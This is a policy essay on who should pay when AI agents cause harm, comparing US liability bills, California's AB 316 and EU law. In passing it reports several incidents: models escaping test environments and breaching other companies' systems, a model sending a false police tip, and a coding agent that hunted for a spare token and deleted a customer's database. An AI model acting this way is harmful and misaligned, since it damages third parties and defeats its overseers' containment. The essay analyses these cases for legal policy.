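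With liability alone, the maker of the low-risk agent would have to spend $20 on the basic guard to save $15 in damages, so it leaves the guard out. The maker of the high-risk agent builds the full guard because it expects to save more in damages than the guard costs. A rule requiring the basic guard makes the first maker add it, and liability still leads the second maker to exceed the minimum. Liability also allows the rule to be less strict. Without lawsuits, the regulator's best choice is to require the full guard from everyone, which wastes money on the low-risk agent. The figures leave out legal and regulatory expenses, which could cancel an advantage as small as $30.

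### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration mostly favors liability. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

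FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat agents as independent actors. His position is compatible with Bessent's but narrower, because it leaves open whether the user or the maker should pay. Bessent's word "creators" suggests the maker should, but existing law doesn't clearly support that. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The administration is therefore relying on courts to settle the question.

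The Trump administration has also used methods that look more like regulation. On September 29, AI executives signed a White House commitment that lists "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. Trump called it "morally binding," according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A victim couldn't sue a company merely for breaking a moral promise, but might cite the document as evidence of what a careful company does.

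On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to repair any harm. Stanciuc writes that the Force's statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The Force said it would not tolerate delay but didn't specify a penalty. A reporting duty with a penalty would make lawsuits more effective, because victims can't sue over incidents they never hear about.

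Congress is divided, but not strictly along party lines. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called agents "a product" and said their makers should pay when reckless design causes serious damage. Other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair practices could already support civil claims. He still urged Congress to make both developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

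A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government step in before the damage is complete. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. An ordinary coding agent that deletes a customer's database would probably never trigger this power.

### The breaches during testing

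Much of this activity followed several incidents in mid-2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026).

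These breaches happened when containment failed in the makers' own test environments. No customer had chosen the agent, declined a guard or left a token in a file, so the argument for user choice doesn't apply. A rule about default settings in products on sale wouldn't have applied either.

By Shavell's factors, liability should work well here. Hugging Face knew what had happened and who was responsible, and OpenAI could afford to pay. But the law is uncertain. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when nobody told the model to break in. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." This seems right as a warning about criminal law but too strong for every case, since a negligence claim doesn't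 require intent. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, so states could sue even if Hugging Face never does.

### Four American measures compared

Three federal proposals and one California law answer the question of who pays in different ways.

| Measure | Status | Who is liable | Standard | Role of built-in guards |
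| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Announced October 1, 2026 | Developers and operators, for hacking | Developers: no reasonable safeguards. Operators: knowing recklessness | Central to the developer's liability |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 | Developers | Liable even with reasonable care | Prevent accidents but are not a complete defense |
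| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Introduced September 29, 2025 | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Negligence, or strict liability for a defect | A missing guard can be the defect |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Nobody new | Removes one defense | Matter only under existing law |

Hawley wrote the first proposal with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut. It would amend the federal hacking law. The fullest account of its terms is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage.

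Before the announcement, Hawley had described the developer's standard as reckless design, which is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards, so the bill's final wording matters. Reports also disagree about the bill's status. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, says it was introduced, while LaCasse describes only plans to introduce it. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced."

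The bill would give makers a direct reason to build containment, but only against hacking. It might not help PocketOS, because the agent used PocketOS's own token and Anysphere could argue that nobody had broken into anything.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, would go further on liability. Her draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. A guard would still be worth building when it cost less than the damages it prevented. Bystanders would benefit most, since they wouldn't have to work out what went wrong inside an AI company. But users would have less reason to take care if developers couldn't recover anything from careless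 ones.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is much more modest. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't decide who is liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. In a California lawsuit over PocketOS, Anysphere couldn't defend itself by arguing that Claude had acted autonomously, but it could point to the token PocketOS had left in a file.

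### How the AI LEAD Act would divide the cost

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the most detailed of the four. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it with Hawley, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, or broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

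To prove a design defect, the plaintiff would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as one with a sandbox that the maker had left out. The plaintiff doesn't need an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable," and a court may also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. The second exception resembles Lior's example of the self-driving car that runs a red light. It also partly addresses the concern of the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that favors strict liability for catastrophic harm because victims can't see the safety choices made inside AI laboratories.

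Several provisions would help PocketOS if the bill became law:

- Financial injury counts as harm, which avoids much of the difficulty with the economic-loss rule.
- A product's "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviors, so Anysphere couldn't say that searching for spare tokens was no part of its design.
- Contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability are unenforceable.
- The law would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the harm came earlier, and victims would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause.

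The bill also addresses the *Robinson* defense, under which a maker isn't responsible for an accident after a buyer destroys a guard. A developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification," but that term covers only changes the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated, so turning off approval prompts in a documented settings menu wouldn't qualify.

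The bill's definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court would have to decide whether PocketOS could sue in its own name. Railway probably wouldn't be liable under the bill at all, because the bill covers AI systems and a deletion API isn't one, although the API's lack of a delay was arguably the worse design.

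The bill treats deployers generously, making them liable as developers only if they substantially modify the product or intentionally misuse it. If a business carelessly gave its agent too much access, the victim would have to sue the developer or rely on state law. There is an exception when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can then be liable in its place, which is useful for open-weight models. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the same bill as introduced, contains no rule for reducing damages when the injured party was also careless. Courts might borrow one from state law, but without it, users would have less reason to protect their tokens.

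### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU is using both lawsuits after harm and rules before it. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. In a 2026 survey of AI liability, Axios still expected it to take effect that December. Because a directive works through national laws, victims in a country that passes its law late may have to wait. Agents already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, at least until their makers substantially change the agents.

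The directive settles that software is a product, whether the user installs it or uses it through the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider foreseeable use and the product's ability to learn after release. Liability is strict, and the maker can't exclude it by contract. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a victim could sue both a model developer and an agent builder.

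It also makes a victim's case easier to prove. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

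These rules would not help a European PocketOS. Only natural persons can claim, not companies, and the directive covers the destruction of data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. This exclusion is stricter than the one for physical property, so a freelancer can claim for a damaged laptop used for both work and private purposes, but not for destroyed files used for both. The car rental firms' claims would fail for the same reasons. A private driver who arrived to find no reservation would also fail, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. All of them would have to rely on contracts and national law. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it.

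A private user is in a much better position. Suppose an agent permanently deletes a woman's family photographs while tidying her computer. She could argue that people are entitled to expect a delay or a copy before a permanent deletion, and could ask the court for the maker's logs. But if she can restore the photographs free of charge from a backup, she has no loss to claim. If she can't, their value is mostly sentimental, and national law decides whether that counts. A court can also reduce her damages if she was careless. Many such claims would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, though EU rules on collective actions let consumer groups sue on behalf of many people.

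The directive therefore protects the people least able to judge an agent's safeguards and leaves businesses to protect themselves. That division makes sense for a bank with its own security staff, but it is harsh on a small firm that accepts standard terms and knows little more about tokens than the woman with the photographs.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets rules that makers must follow whether or not anyone suffers harm. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Makers must sell them with a "secure by default configuration" unless a product is tailored to a business customer that agrees otherwise. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the main security requirements up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

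From September 11, 2026, the adopted text requires makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, beginning with a warning within 24 hours. The duty to ship secure defaults starts on December 11, 2027. Products that reach the market before then are exempt from that duty unless their makers later modify them substantially.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring guards that are on by default, but it doesn't mention sandboxes for agents. A regulator could reasonably decide that a coding agent with unrestricted network access isn't secure by default. The maker could reply that the Act concerns cybersecurity, and that an agent deleting a database with a valid token is a mistake rather than a security failure. Technical standards or enforcement will have to settle the question.

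The Act would probably have applied to Cursor, which is installed software, if the company had sold the same product in Europe after the 2027 date. It is less likely to cover Railway, because a hosting service is not generally a product under the Act. So European law, like the AI LEAD Act, might not cover the guard that would most clearly have saved the database. Both EU laws also exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which spares volunteers but leaves their users without these protections.

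The EU's two laws reinforce each other in a way that fits Shavell's model. From late 2027, a private user harmed by an agent with insecure defaults could argue that the maker broke the Cyber Resilience Act, and a court could then presume a defect. The AI LEAD Act goes further by treating any product that violates an applicable safety rule as defective. But the United States has no comparable federal safety rules for agents, so that provision would have little effect on them.

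### What the saw record suggests

Neither the *Osorio* verdict nor two decades of CPSC rulemaking made AIM, the blade-stopping system, standard on American table saws. A rough calculation helps explain why lawsuits had so little effect. By Ryobi's account, one lawyer had filed roughly 90 suits by 2012. If users won half of them, the same share as in the six known verdicts, and collected $1.5 million each time, as Osorio did, the makers would have paid about $68 million over several years. Adding AIM to every new bench saw would have cost about $100 million a year, even at CPSC's lowest estimate. The makers' total could be higher, because other lawyers may have filed more suits and the settlements are not public. But about 30,000 people a year went to emergency rooms, so the makers paid for only a small part of the harm, which is an example of Shavell's third factor.

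The failure of the rule bears more on his first factor. CPSC couldn't establish how much safer the newer blade guards were, and opponents could always cite that missing evidence, the patents or the price. Lawsuits and regulation also failed to support each other. Because no rule required AIM, each plaintiff had to prove anew that a saw without it was defective, and each jury could disagree with the one before.

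Agent makers may need less pressure to add guards, since theirs cost far less to add. Railway and Cursor both changed their defaults within weeks of the PocketOS accident, without a verdict or a rule. Publicity and competition may have helped those customers more than lawsuits or rules would have. But publicity and competition are less likely to help bystanders, since people choosing an agent may not object to one that moves them up a waiting list at other people's expense.
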